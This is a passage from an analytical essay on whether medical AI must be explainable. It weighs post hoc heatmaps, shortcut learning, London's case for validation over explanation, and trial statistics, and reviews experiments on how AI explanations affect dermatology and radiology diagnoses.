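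A doctor can question a second physician, but the procedure is expensive because the doctor and the software in the invented clinic disagree about 374 of the 1,000 patients. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) agrees that such a conflict calls for a procedure and that post hoc explanations may not resolve it, but warns that a second physician may introduce subjectivity. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so a doctor must justify agreeing with the system as well as overruling it. The table supports them, because the doctor and the software both miss the same one of the 50 melanomas. That number would rise to five if she missed every melanoma that the software misses, and the procedure would not send any of those patients to a second physician because she and the software would agree.

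### Finding bias

Explanations can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which patients in intensive care would die. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. If the pattern of religious visits changed, the model's predictions could become wrong. DeGrave and colleagues examined models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using heatmaps and a second network that altered the images to show what distinguished the categories. Some of the models relied on the patient's position or on the letter that marks the right side of the X-ray.

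A partial explanation was enough to discredit those models, because relying on even one illegitimate feature is reason not to trust them. But a partial explanation can't show that a model is trustworthy. The mole software may do worse on dark skin even if its heatmaps never highlight a ruler.

The error rate for each group of patients is the most direct evidence of that kind of bias. Blackman and Veerapen note that a readable model trained on unrepresentative data will also be biased. But Rueda and colleagues, whom they quote, argue that comparing performance across groups doesn't solve the problem, because an opaque procedure prevents anyone from checking that a decision is free of inappropriate considerations. This concern is reasonable where a hospital rations intensive care beds, because people refused a bed can ask whether the grounds were fair as well as whether the model was accurate.

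In either case, developers and regulators need the explanation most, because they can compare thousands of outputs. A family doctor who sees one heatmap at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern, so she needs to know what the developers and regulators found.

### Catching errors in a single case

The doctor needs to know whether the software is wrong about the patient in front of her. Amann and colleagues argue that explanations help clinicians recognise false positives and false negatives, for instance when a patient's data look unusual. This would require a second-level explanation with high fidelity, given while the patient is still there.

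A partial explanation would help the doctor catch only some errors. If a heatmap accurately shows that the ruler caused the flag, the doctor can take another photograph without it. But if the software misclassified a harmless border of the mole as dangerous, the heatmap would highlight the mole, just as it would for a correct flag. Amann and colleagues themselves note that random errors will probably go unnoticed when the physician agrees with the system.

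The explanation can also be wrong, which gives the system a second way to err, as Bradshaw and colleagues observe (quoted in Blackman and Veerapen). An inaccurate heatmap might lead the doctor to dismiss a correct flag. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help clinicians catch more errors than they cause. Blackman and Veerapen cite one study in which radiologists struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

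### Keeping a person responsible

Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler argue, in a paper that Blackman and Veerapen discuss, that it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a decision while denying her the means to understand it. Holm similarly says that clinicians should have the means to take on their responsibility for weighing evidence, and that a requirement for explanations "seems to support this". Amann and colleagues fear that doctors who can't assess an output will follow it to protect themselves from blame.

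Yoon and colleagues defend the link between explanations and responsibility with a thought experiment, which Blackman and Veerapen quote. The experiment compares two cases that differ only in how interpretable the system is. In both, the system is well tested and makes the same error, which harms a patient. If the doctor is more accountable in one case than in the other, interpretability must matter to accountability.

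An explanation probably does affect how much a doctor is to blame. A doctor who saw that a ruler in the photograph had caused the software to flag a mole, and arranged surgery anyway, would be more to blame than one who had no way of knowing. But this shows only that an explanation can increase her responsibility. Without one, she is still responsible for using the software on the kind of patient it was tested on, looking at the mole herself and taking a usable photograph. Blackman and Veerapen similarly say that a doctor's culpability depends on how reasonable her decision process was, since good decisions can lead to bad outcomes.

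To be responsible for a decision that uses the model's output, the doctor needs to know what the output means, how often it is wrong and when not to use it. She also needs the time and authority to overrule it. A partial explanation of the model is enough if it covers these facts. If her clinic required her to follow every flag, even a perfect explanation would not make her responsible.

### Learning new medicine

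A model may have found a previously unknown relationship between a feature and a disease. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues consider improving future care the most compelling reason to require scientific or causal explanations.

This argument needs the most demanding kind of explanation, one that covers the disease as well as the model. Mattioli and Pelillo discuss Russo and Williamson's view that a causal claim requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a statistical dependence. A heatmap provides neither, but it can suggest where to look. For example, if maps for melanoma kept highlighting the skin around the mole, researchers could test whether sun damage there predicts the cancer. A partial explanation is therefore enough to start an investigation, as long as nobody treats it as the result.

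Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who warn that a convincing mechanism can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Some drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats turned out to increase deaths when doctors gave them as a precaution after a heart attack.

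The argument from learning gives researchers a good reason to study models. But they can study them months later using stored photographs, so the argument doesn't show that the family doctor needs an explanation before she refers her patient.

### How the published arguments divide

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals and found no consensus on whether explainability is necessary, and no trend over six years. They sorted the arguments into nine themes, including trust, justice, liability and scientific discovery. Writers who think explainability is unnecessary tend to follow the philosopher Alex John London, who gives priority to accuracy. Those who think it is necessary tend to follow Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

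In their review, Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments so far don't make explainability necessary for clinical AI in general. One of their reasons is that explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm can't outperform the best one overall. That is true, but developers have limited data and no guarantee of finding the best algorithm in either set. A readable model may help them find errors in the data, as it did in Rudin's work on the New York electrical grid.

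Their more important point is that many arguments for explainability confuse opaque AI with AI that decides on its own. They find the case against opaque AI that decides on its own compelling, because patients must be able to understand and appeal a decision. If a clinician makes the decision and the software is only one of her sources, she can give the patient her own reasons, and he can challenge them. Da Silva, whom they quote, also treats the need for a human decision-maker and the need for explainability as separate questions.

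The distinction is sound, but a product's label doesn't show how a clinic uses the software. Suppose the family doctor becomes so busy that she sends home all 765 patients whose moles the software didn't flag, without looking at the moles herself. The manual may still call the product decision support, but for those patients the software has made the decision alone. Five of them have melanoma, and on the invented figures she would have been suspicious of four of the five moles if she had looked.

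## The case that tested performance is enough

The Validation View holds that adequate tests are enough to justify relying on an output. Someone who accepts it doesn't have to approve of what the doctor in the mole case did. The tests measured how well the software sorts moles, but not what happens to patients when the doctor stops looking at the moles herself, so they don't justify her in stopping.

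The best-known argument for the view is the one London published in 2019.

### London's argument

London starts from what people expect of experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a thicker pillar, because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter and can put numbers on them. It seems reasonable to expect the same of doctors and their software, but London thinks medicine doesn't know enough to meet that standard. His argument runs roughly like this:

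1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is much less complete than engineering's.
2. Doctors have used effective treatments long before anyone could explain them.
3. Plausible explanations have turned out to be false and have harmed patients.
4. So in medicine, careful testing of whether something works should count for more than an explanation of why it works.
5. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests. Choosing it because it is simpler puts patients at risk, unless it benefits them in some other way that makes up for this.

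Medicine offers plenty of evidence for the second step. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium they were still uncertain why it steadies mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that other writers add penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy to the list.

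London also supports the third step with the example of the false theory that led surgeons to remove whole breasts. A similar mistake led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because the treated group had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group.

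London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show a benefit that offsets the lost accuracy. He adds that researchers can measure a program's errors more easily than those of a doctor, who may not be able to say why she thinks a trial's result doesn't apply to her frail patient.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The breast cancer cases show that an explanation can't replace a test, so the fourth step follows if the choice is between testing and explaining. But the cases don't show that an explanation adds nothing once the tests are done.

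London's examples also mostly concern explanations of a disease or a treatment rather than a model. Doctors prescribed lithium without knowing how it worked, but they knew the pill contained lithium. The family doctor can't be sure what her software detects, because a product sold and trialled as a melanoma detector may really be detecting rulers in the images.

London doubts that it helps much to know what a model responds to when its associations aren't causal. He cites a model that linked a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. Knowing this doesn't help a hospital keep patients from coming back. But a patient has a negative test only if somebody ordered one, so the model may be responding to what doctors suspected. If the hospital started testing everyone, the prediction could become wrong. Someone who knew of the association could anticipate that.

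### The tests he asks for

London asks for more than accuracy alone. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which developers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and to discourage other likely uses. He also wants developers to find out where a system becomes inaccurate and to test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics.

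London wants a prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows their outcomes, before a hospital adopts a system. The trial should compare the system with usual care and measure results that matter to patients. Where software and clinicians do the same task, researchers should compare their accuracy directly. After adoption, someone has to keep auditing the system as conditions change.

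Few of the melanoma studies meet this standard. The Swedish trial of a smartphone app was prospective, but no patient's care depended on the app's result, so the trial couldn't show whether using the app would benefit patients. To find out, researchers would have to give the app to some clinics and not others, then count late diagnoses and unnecessary operations in both groups.

### Computational reliabilism

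A related defence of opaque systems comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. Their theory, computational reliabilism, says that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take the definition from Durán's earlier work with Formanek on computer simulations. It compares two probabilities:

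P(next results trustworthy | a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | an unreliable process whose first results were right by luck)

Suppose a clinic refers patients by coin toss and happens to refer nine of the first ten who have melanoma. It will still miss about half of the next fifty. A reliable system's good record, unlike the coin's, is a reason to expect more good results.

The difficulty is to tell a reliable system from a lucky one. Durán and Formanek propose four indicators, which might look like this for the mole software:

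- Verification and validation. Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with data from the world, such as biopsy results.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the core of the model or only an accident of how someone built it. The developer could retrain the network from different random weights and see whether it still flags the same moles.
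- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, including how similar networks have done in other clinics.
- Expert knowledge, such as dermatologists' judgement of the results.

Durán and Jongsma put most weight on expert knowledge because medicine depends so heavily on it. They also add transparency as an indicator, but they seem to waver on whether it is required. They present the theory as not requiring transparency, yet later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. The first position fits the rest of their argument better.

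That argument includes an objection to post hoc explanations. Suppose a developer explains an opaque algorithm A with a second program P, which draws a heatmap. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe that the heatmap represents A. P is opaque too, so the developer has only moved the problem from A to P. This is a good reason not to trust a heatmap just because the heatmap looks convincing. But P can be tested, for example by covering the highlighted area and running A again. If tests can justify trust in A despite its opacity, they can also justify trust in P.

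Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, thinks computational reliabilism is too vague to guide anyone. Its definition only requires a reliable system to do better than an unreliable one, which can be a very low bar. Software that finds 60% of melanomas does better than a coin flip, but it would miss 20 of the 50 in the mole case. The four indicators also lack thresholds and procedures for medical AI. Grote regards the theory as a promising research program that is not yet a full theory. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, write that one of the most prominent worries their commentators shared was about its merits as an alternative to transparency.

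Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that an algorithm's reliability doesn't settle what to do. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups are putting safety first, and both may believe the algorithm. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

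### How software differs from a drug

London asks regulators to treat AI much like other medical interventions. Grote's main objection is that drug trial results carry over to new places better than software trial results do. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume the drug will work about as well elsewhere, though philosophers of science dispute how far this holds. An AI system can do much worse at another hospital in the same city.

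The software's performance depends on its input, and the next hospital may use a different camera, treat different patients or label its data differently. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. It can worsen any statistical model's performance, but Grote considers deep networks particularly vulnerable because they take in so many variables.

His example from practice is a system that detects diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but when Beede and colleagues (2020) studied its use in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images from one hospital because the lighting there was poor. Durán and Jongsma also mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

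More recent melanoma results also vary. The Swedish app found a much larger share of melanomas than the AI systems in the 2026 review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues did on average. The studies tested different products on different patients, so distribution shift alone may not explain the difference. But a clinic that buys such software can't assume that the best published figure will hold for its own patients.

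A second problem is that a network may learn a shortcut during training. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The COVID-19 models that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined in 2021 are the standard historical example. Grote reports that many of them had high diagnostic accuracy despite relying on features such as text markers.

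Ordinary validation can miss a shortcut because the test patients often come from the same source as the training data. Suppose that rulers appear in 80% of a developer's melanoma photographs and in 10% of its photographs of harmless moles. Software that flags every photograph with a ruler, and ignores the mole, will have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% when the developer tests it on new patients from the same archive. With this software, the family doctor who never uses a ruler would find none of her 50 melanomas, while her colleague who puts a ruler beside every mole would refer all 1,000 patients.

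The comparison with drugs also understates how thoroughly software can be tested. A developer can rerun the mole software on ten thousand stored photographs, alter one detail and run it again without harming anyone, whereas a drug company can't give the same patient the same pill twice under identical conditions. But a drug company can't change the molecule without new approval, while a software company may retrain its network, and the old results then describe a version no longer in use.

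### Which faults testing finds

Someone who accepts all this might conclude that clinicians need explanations after all, or that developers need to test better. It depends on the fault. The judgements in this table concern the mole software:

| Fault | What better testing would reveal | What an explanation would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to rulers | A fall in accuracy at a clinic that uses rulers differently | The ruler, if the heatmap is faithful and someone looks at enough of them |
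| A dim room spoils the photographs | The problem, within days of a trial in that room | Very little, since the network may be working as usual |
| It misses more melanomas on dark skin | A higher miss rate, if the test includes enough such patients | Usually nothing, because the heatmap marks the mole either way |
| A new camera changes the colours | A fall in accuracy, once pathologists have confirmed the diagnoses | Perhaps a reliance on colour, which would warn the developer in advance |

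Testing in varied places finds more of these faults, but it can be slow, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. A test at another hospital could have shown that something was wrong with the COVID-19 models, but not that they were responding to text markers.

Grote similarly thinks heatmaps are very useful for spotting glaring shortcuts but too coarse to show how a model works as a whole, partly because each one covers a single image. Grouping the heatmaps of many patients would help somewhat.

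He also says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Developers could instead train on larger and more varied data, or remove misleading details, such as rulers, from the images. He doubts that either remedy would be enough by itself, because medical datasets are small, privacy rules limit sharing, and images contain too many potentially misleading details to remove them all.

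Grote describes a thorough check by Tomašev and colleagues (2019), who trained a network to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They tested whether it could also predict known biological markers of the condition, and they set the weights of individual inputs to zero to see how the prediction changed. Grote calls these tests a useful sanity check but says they can't guarantee stable performance, because the network had so many inputs. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, so researchers who find that a network relies on some input may not know whether that input has a real connection to the disease.

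### How many cases a test needs

Even a perfectly designed trial has a statistical limit. Suppose a rival company tests its mole software on 300 melanomas and misses none. It is tempting to conclude that the software doesn't miss melanomas. But if its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n melanomas is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a program that misses one melanoma in a hundred would still get a perfect result in about one such trial in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, the trial rules out only miss rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest miss rate a perfect result can't rule out is about 3/n. To rule out a miss rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 melanomas without a miss.

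These are numbers of melanomas, not patients. If 5% of patients have melanoma, a trial needs about 6,000 people to include 300 melanomas and about 60,000 to include 3,000. A trial at a screening day where 1% of people have melanoma would need five times as many people.

Groups that are rare in the trial are a greater problem. In a trial with as few non-White participants as PROVE-AI, people with dark skin could quite possibly account for only 4% of the 300 melanomas, or 12. Detecting all 12 would still leave open a miss rate of up to 22% for these patients, even if the trial's overall results were excellent.

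The calculation also assumes that the 300 melanomas are a random sample of those the software will be used on, and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. A new camera can make the first assumption false. The 300 successes then show much less about how the software will perform, and the company has to start collecting cases again.

Experiments on the model can get around part of this limit, but only for faults that a developer already suspects. If she suspects that rulers in photographs affect the model's output, she can digitally remove the ruler from a hundred photographs and learn more about that fault than she would from an ordinary trial of thousands.

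With an interpretable model, she doesn't even need the photographs. In the earlier two-weight model, a 40-year-old's age contributes 0.8 to the score, so the width has to contribute more than 2.7 to push it over the cutoff of 3.5. Anyone can see from the formula that, in patients of that age, the model will clear every mole narrower than about 8.7 mm, including any melanomas. No test of an opaque network could establish such a general fact with certainty. Patient data is still needed to find out how many melanomas in 40-year-olds are that small.

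### Accuracy and what doctors do with it

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that London misdirects his charge of lethal prejudice, which may apply instead to preferring the most accurate system however opaque it is. A diagnosis improves a patient's health only if a doctor acts on it, so the benefit to patients depends on how doctors respond to the system's output as well as on how often that output is correct.

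Hatherley and colleagues give two reasons why an opaque system might do worse in practice. One is that clinicians may not want it. In a study by Cai and colleagues, some pathologists saw the AI's job as only to point out suspicious areas, and one of them said it didn't have to be very accurate for that. If doctors avoid opaque systems, designers have a reason to build readable ones, even if their preference is a prejudice.

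The other reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. Hatherley and colleagues report that it is most common among experts, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and among people who find the system opaque.

In the mole case, even a small change in doctors' behaviour could matter. Suppose the developer also offers an interpretable model with a sensitivity of 86%, so that it finds 43 of the 50 melanomas and the opaque software finds 45. If reading the model lets doctors catch 2 of its 7 misses, both options find the same number. For example, a doctor might see that the model cleared a mole because it was narrow and the patient was young, notice that it gave no weight to a dark spot, and refer the patient anyway.

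This calculation assumes that:

- doctors catch none of the opaque software's 5 misses
- they follow every correct flag from either model
- both models flag the same number of harmless moles, and doctors refer no extra healthy patients while looking for misses
- every missed melanoma does equal harm

The first assumption is the most doubtful. A competent doctor who looks at every mole will catch some misses without reading anything. The general formula is

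melanomas referred = 50 × [s × f + (1 − s) × r]

where s is the model's sensitivity, f is the share of its correct flags that doctors follow, and r is the share of its misses that they catch. With f = 1, the interpretable model has to meet these targets:

| Misses doctors catch with the opaque software | Melanomas referred | Misses they must catch with the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45 | 2 of 7 (29%) |
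| 2 of 5 | 47 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| 4 of 5 | 49 | 6 of 7 (86%) |

So the better doctors are at catching the opaque software's errors, the more the interpretable model has to help them catch its own. But the gap between the two models also matters less. If doctors caught 80% of either model's misses, they would refer 49 melanomas with the opaque software and 48.6 with the interpretable model.

Algorithm aversion affects how many correct flags doctors act on. If doctors disregarded 2 of the opaque software's 45 correct flags and none of the interpretable model's, the opaque software would lose its advantage. But doctors who read the interpretable model might find reasons to dismiss its correct flags, which would increase the opaque software's advantage.

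False alarms can also decide the comparison. The family doctor considered a missed melanoma 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so to her, missing two more melanomas is as bad as making 100 unnecessary referrals. If the interpretable model produced 90 false alarms instead of 190, she should be indifferent between the two models.

Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy can't decide between the two models. But this is less of a problem for London than they suggest, because he asks for prospective trials that measure outcomes. Such a trial would measure what doctors do with each model. Grote similarly complains that London's account leaves out the interplay between clinicians and software and makes the clinician basically deferential. A trial could measure that interplay too, though it would not by itself give the doctor a way to tell which patients the software has got wrong.

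The argument from doctors' preferences is weaker. Doctors' preference for readable systems gives a company a commercial reason to build them, but if that preference leads to more deaths, a hospital could also try to change it by showing doctors the results of a good trial.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

London's fifth step matters only if simpler models are less accurate. Many computer scientists have assumed they are. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a project on explainable AI and described "an inherent tension" between a system's performance and its explainability. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data. She and Radin argue that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without first showing that no interpretable model can match it.

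The evidence on risk scores largely supports her. On the pneumonia data, a readable model did slightly better than an opaque one. Mattioli and Pelillo concluded in 2026 that interpretable models can reach state-of-the-art performance and that researchers should look for designs that are both accurate and explainable.

Opaque models are harder to replace when the task is diagnosing from images. Grote points out that the studies in which AI first matched medical experts at this task all used deep networks, and he considers regression models and decision trees unlikely to work as well. He also doubts that people can always make good use of simple models, and cites research suggesting that they struggle to notice glitches even in quite simple ones because they have too much information to take in. If so, being able to read the model might not be enough for doctors to catch 2 of the 7 misses.

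Grote is more hopeful about networks with readable parts. BagNets, for example, judge many small patches of an image separately and add up the results, so anyone can see how much each patch contributed. One BagNet performed nearly as well as the best deep networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

He also discusses a mammography model by Barnett and colleagues (2021), which compares the edge of a breast lump with stored examples. Radiologists had marked the edges on some of the training images, and the training program penalised the network for using other parts of the picture. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.91, and the model's was about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have done, so the study can't show how much making the model readable reduced its accuracy.

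Some of the apparent advantage of the best opaque models may not be real. Grote cites a review by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, who found that the scores of the top medical imaging models were very noisy on a different benchmark. He expects constrained models to give more stable results across hospitals, even if they look less impressive on a benchmark. He would choose a model that people understand reasonably well over one that does brilliantly in some conditions but can fail badly in others. He admits that this is partly a value judgement, and that better opaque models could overturn the evidence.

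A trial of ordinary size would be too small to confirm a gap like the one in the mole case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 86%, researchers using separate groups of patients would need roughly 1,000 melanomas for each model. The Swedish trial had 21. Running both models on the same photographs would reduce the number considerably, and it would be reasonable to ask for that comparison from a developer who wants to sell the opaque version because of its accuracy.

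## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

In the invented example, the family doctor would have been suspicious of four of the five melanomas that the software missed. A fluent explanation of why the software cleared those moles might persuade her not to refer the patients. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what the system did not flag. An explanation could reduce this bias by exposing the software's mistakes, or increase it by making them more convincing. Two experiments published in 2026 seem to show opposite effects.

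### Explanations of skin photographs

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested lay people and doctors separately in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right about 10 photographs and wrong about 2. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

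| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons gave the best overall result but also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong, in both cases because people followed the AI more. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the overall change in accuracy is 13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*) with written reasons and 8.6*a* − 14.6(1 − *a*) with the prediction alone. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would therefore still produce higher overall accuracy than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

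The quality of the reasons made little difference. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heatmaps and similar images was most noticeable among the explanations the dermatologists rated poorly.

Each of 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and gave up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. The gain was 25.8 points for those who saw only the prediction and 17.7 points for those who also read GPT-4V's reasons.

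*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding written reasons runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons made physicians less accurate.

The physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, and Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. But the physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5%, so it couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points, while lay people's accuracy started at about 70% and could easily fall by 21.

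The same problem affects their measure of deference. They call a participant deferential if she was right only on cases the AI also got right. Suppose a physician ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each of the two cases it got wrong. She would get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and more of them counted as deferential. Some of the difference in deference may exist only because students get more cases wrong on their own.

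Written reasons did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This could matter in practice, because a doctor who realises she is unsure can ask a specialist.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists were in four groups of 23 to 30. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw a different type of GPT-4 response: its standard short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

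Radiologists who read the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). The 7.2-point difference amounts to about one and a half more correct diagnoses out of 20. The paper's summary gives both differences as percentages, but the analysis shows they are percentage points.

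The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, so the comparison is between a long explanation and a short one or none.

A bigger problem is that the groups didn't receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and about 15 when it gave a short answer. If radiologists accept a correct diagnosis nine times in ten and would otherwise all have got the extra case wrong, that case alone would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

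Spitzer and colleagues accounted for differences in GPT-4's correctness in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether its diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the explanation had no significant effect. They note that the second check excludes the cases where AI support made more of a difference.

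They conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures give little support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, 30.4% of the diagnoses in the step-by-step group matched its answer. In the short-answer group, 25.0% matched when the accompanying explanation was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't. So the radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than the short-answer group.

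They were somewhat more willing to accept GPT-4's correct diagnoses, agreeing at least 90.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% to 90.1% in the short-answer group. They agreed 94.0% of the time even when the argument for a correct diagnosis contained errors, which suggests they weren't checking the argument very closely. The improvement seems to have come mostly from better advice and a greater willingness to take it.

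The list of five diagnoses had a clearly bad effect. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if the explanation was incorrect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

### How far the two experiments conflict

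The physician and radiologist results conflict less than the headline findings suggest. The interval for the effect of adding a language model's reasons to its answer runs from −20.7 to +4.4 points for physicians and from +0.3 to +14.2 for radiologists, so a small benefit of two or three points would be compatible with both.

If the effects really do differ, some features of the experiments are more likely to be responsible than others:

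| | Primary care physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 6 years in practice on average, with images from another specialty | 13.6 years in medicine on average, with images from their own specialty |
| Information about the patient | A photograph | A short history and CT or MRI images |
| What made the diagnosis | An image network | GPT-4 |
| What wrote the explanation | GPT-4V, for a diagnosis the network had already made | GPT-4, before stating its conclusion or alongside it |
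| Accuracy of the AI | About 79% | 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the short answer |

The AI's error rate was almost the same in both experiments, so it probably explains little of the difference in their results. The source of the explanation probably matters more. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V had to give reasons for whatever the image network had predicted, and the prediction stayed the same. In the radiology experiment, asking GPT-4 for reasoning also changed its diagnoses. A hospital choosing between products may care only about the combined effect, but a regulator deciding whether to require explanations needs to know the effect of the explanation alone, which the skin experiment isolates better.

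Expertise helps doctors resist a bad explanation, but they may also need it to use a good one. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows masses in the liver can look for them. A family doctor who reads that a rash has the typical pattern of a rare lymphoma may not know what that pattern looks like.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports the idea that an explanation helps only if it gives people information they lack. It reanalysed two experiments outside medicine. Explanations reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive texts. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly anything readers couldn't work out for themselves.

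Which diagnosis came first, the doctor's or the AI's, could also matter. The skin experiment tested this directly.

### Seeing the AI's output first

Xu, Hu and colleagues asked some participants to judge each photograph before they saw the AI's output. The others saw the output from the start, then gave a final answer after it had disappeared from the screen. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for either lay people or physicians.

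The order may have affected deference. Among lay people, the share counted as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, in those who read GPT-4V's reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That seems too strong, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order. With about 19 physicians per combination, an increase of 19 points corresponds to about four doctors.

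Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because early advice can influence a doctor more whether it is right or wrong. The better order would then depend on how often the AI is right and how serious its mistakes are.

Asking for the doctor's judgement first also lets a clinic compare two independent opinions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure much like the one Kempt and Nagel proposed, in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. It compared this with showing people the AI's advice and an explanation, using four datasets, 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons.

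In one of the datasets, dermatologists diagnosed melanoma. Explanations did not make them more accurate than plain AI advice did, while the independent procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The procedure did worse when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, because they were right only 51.1% of the time on their own, so asking a second person was little better than chance.

### When the AI is systematically wrong

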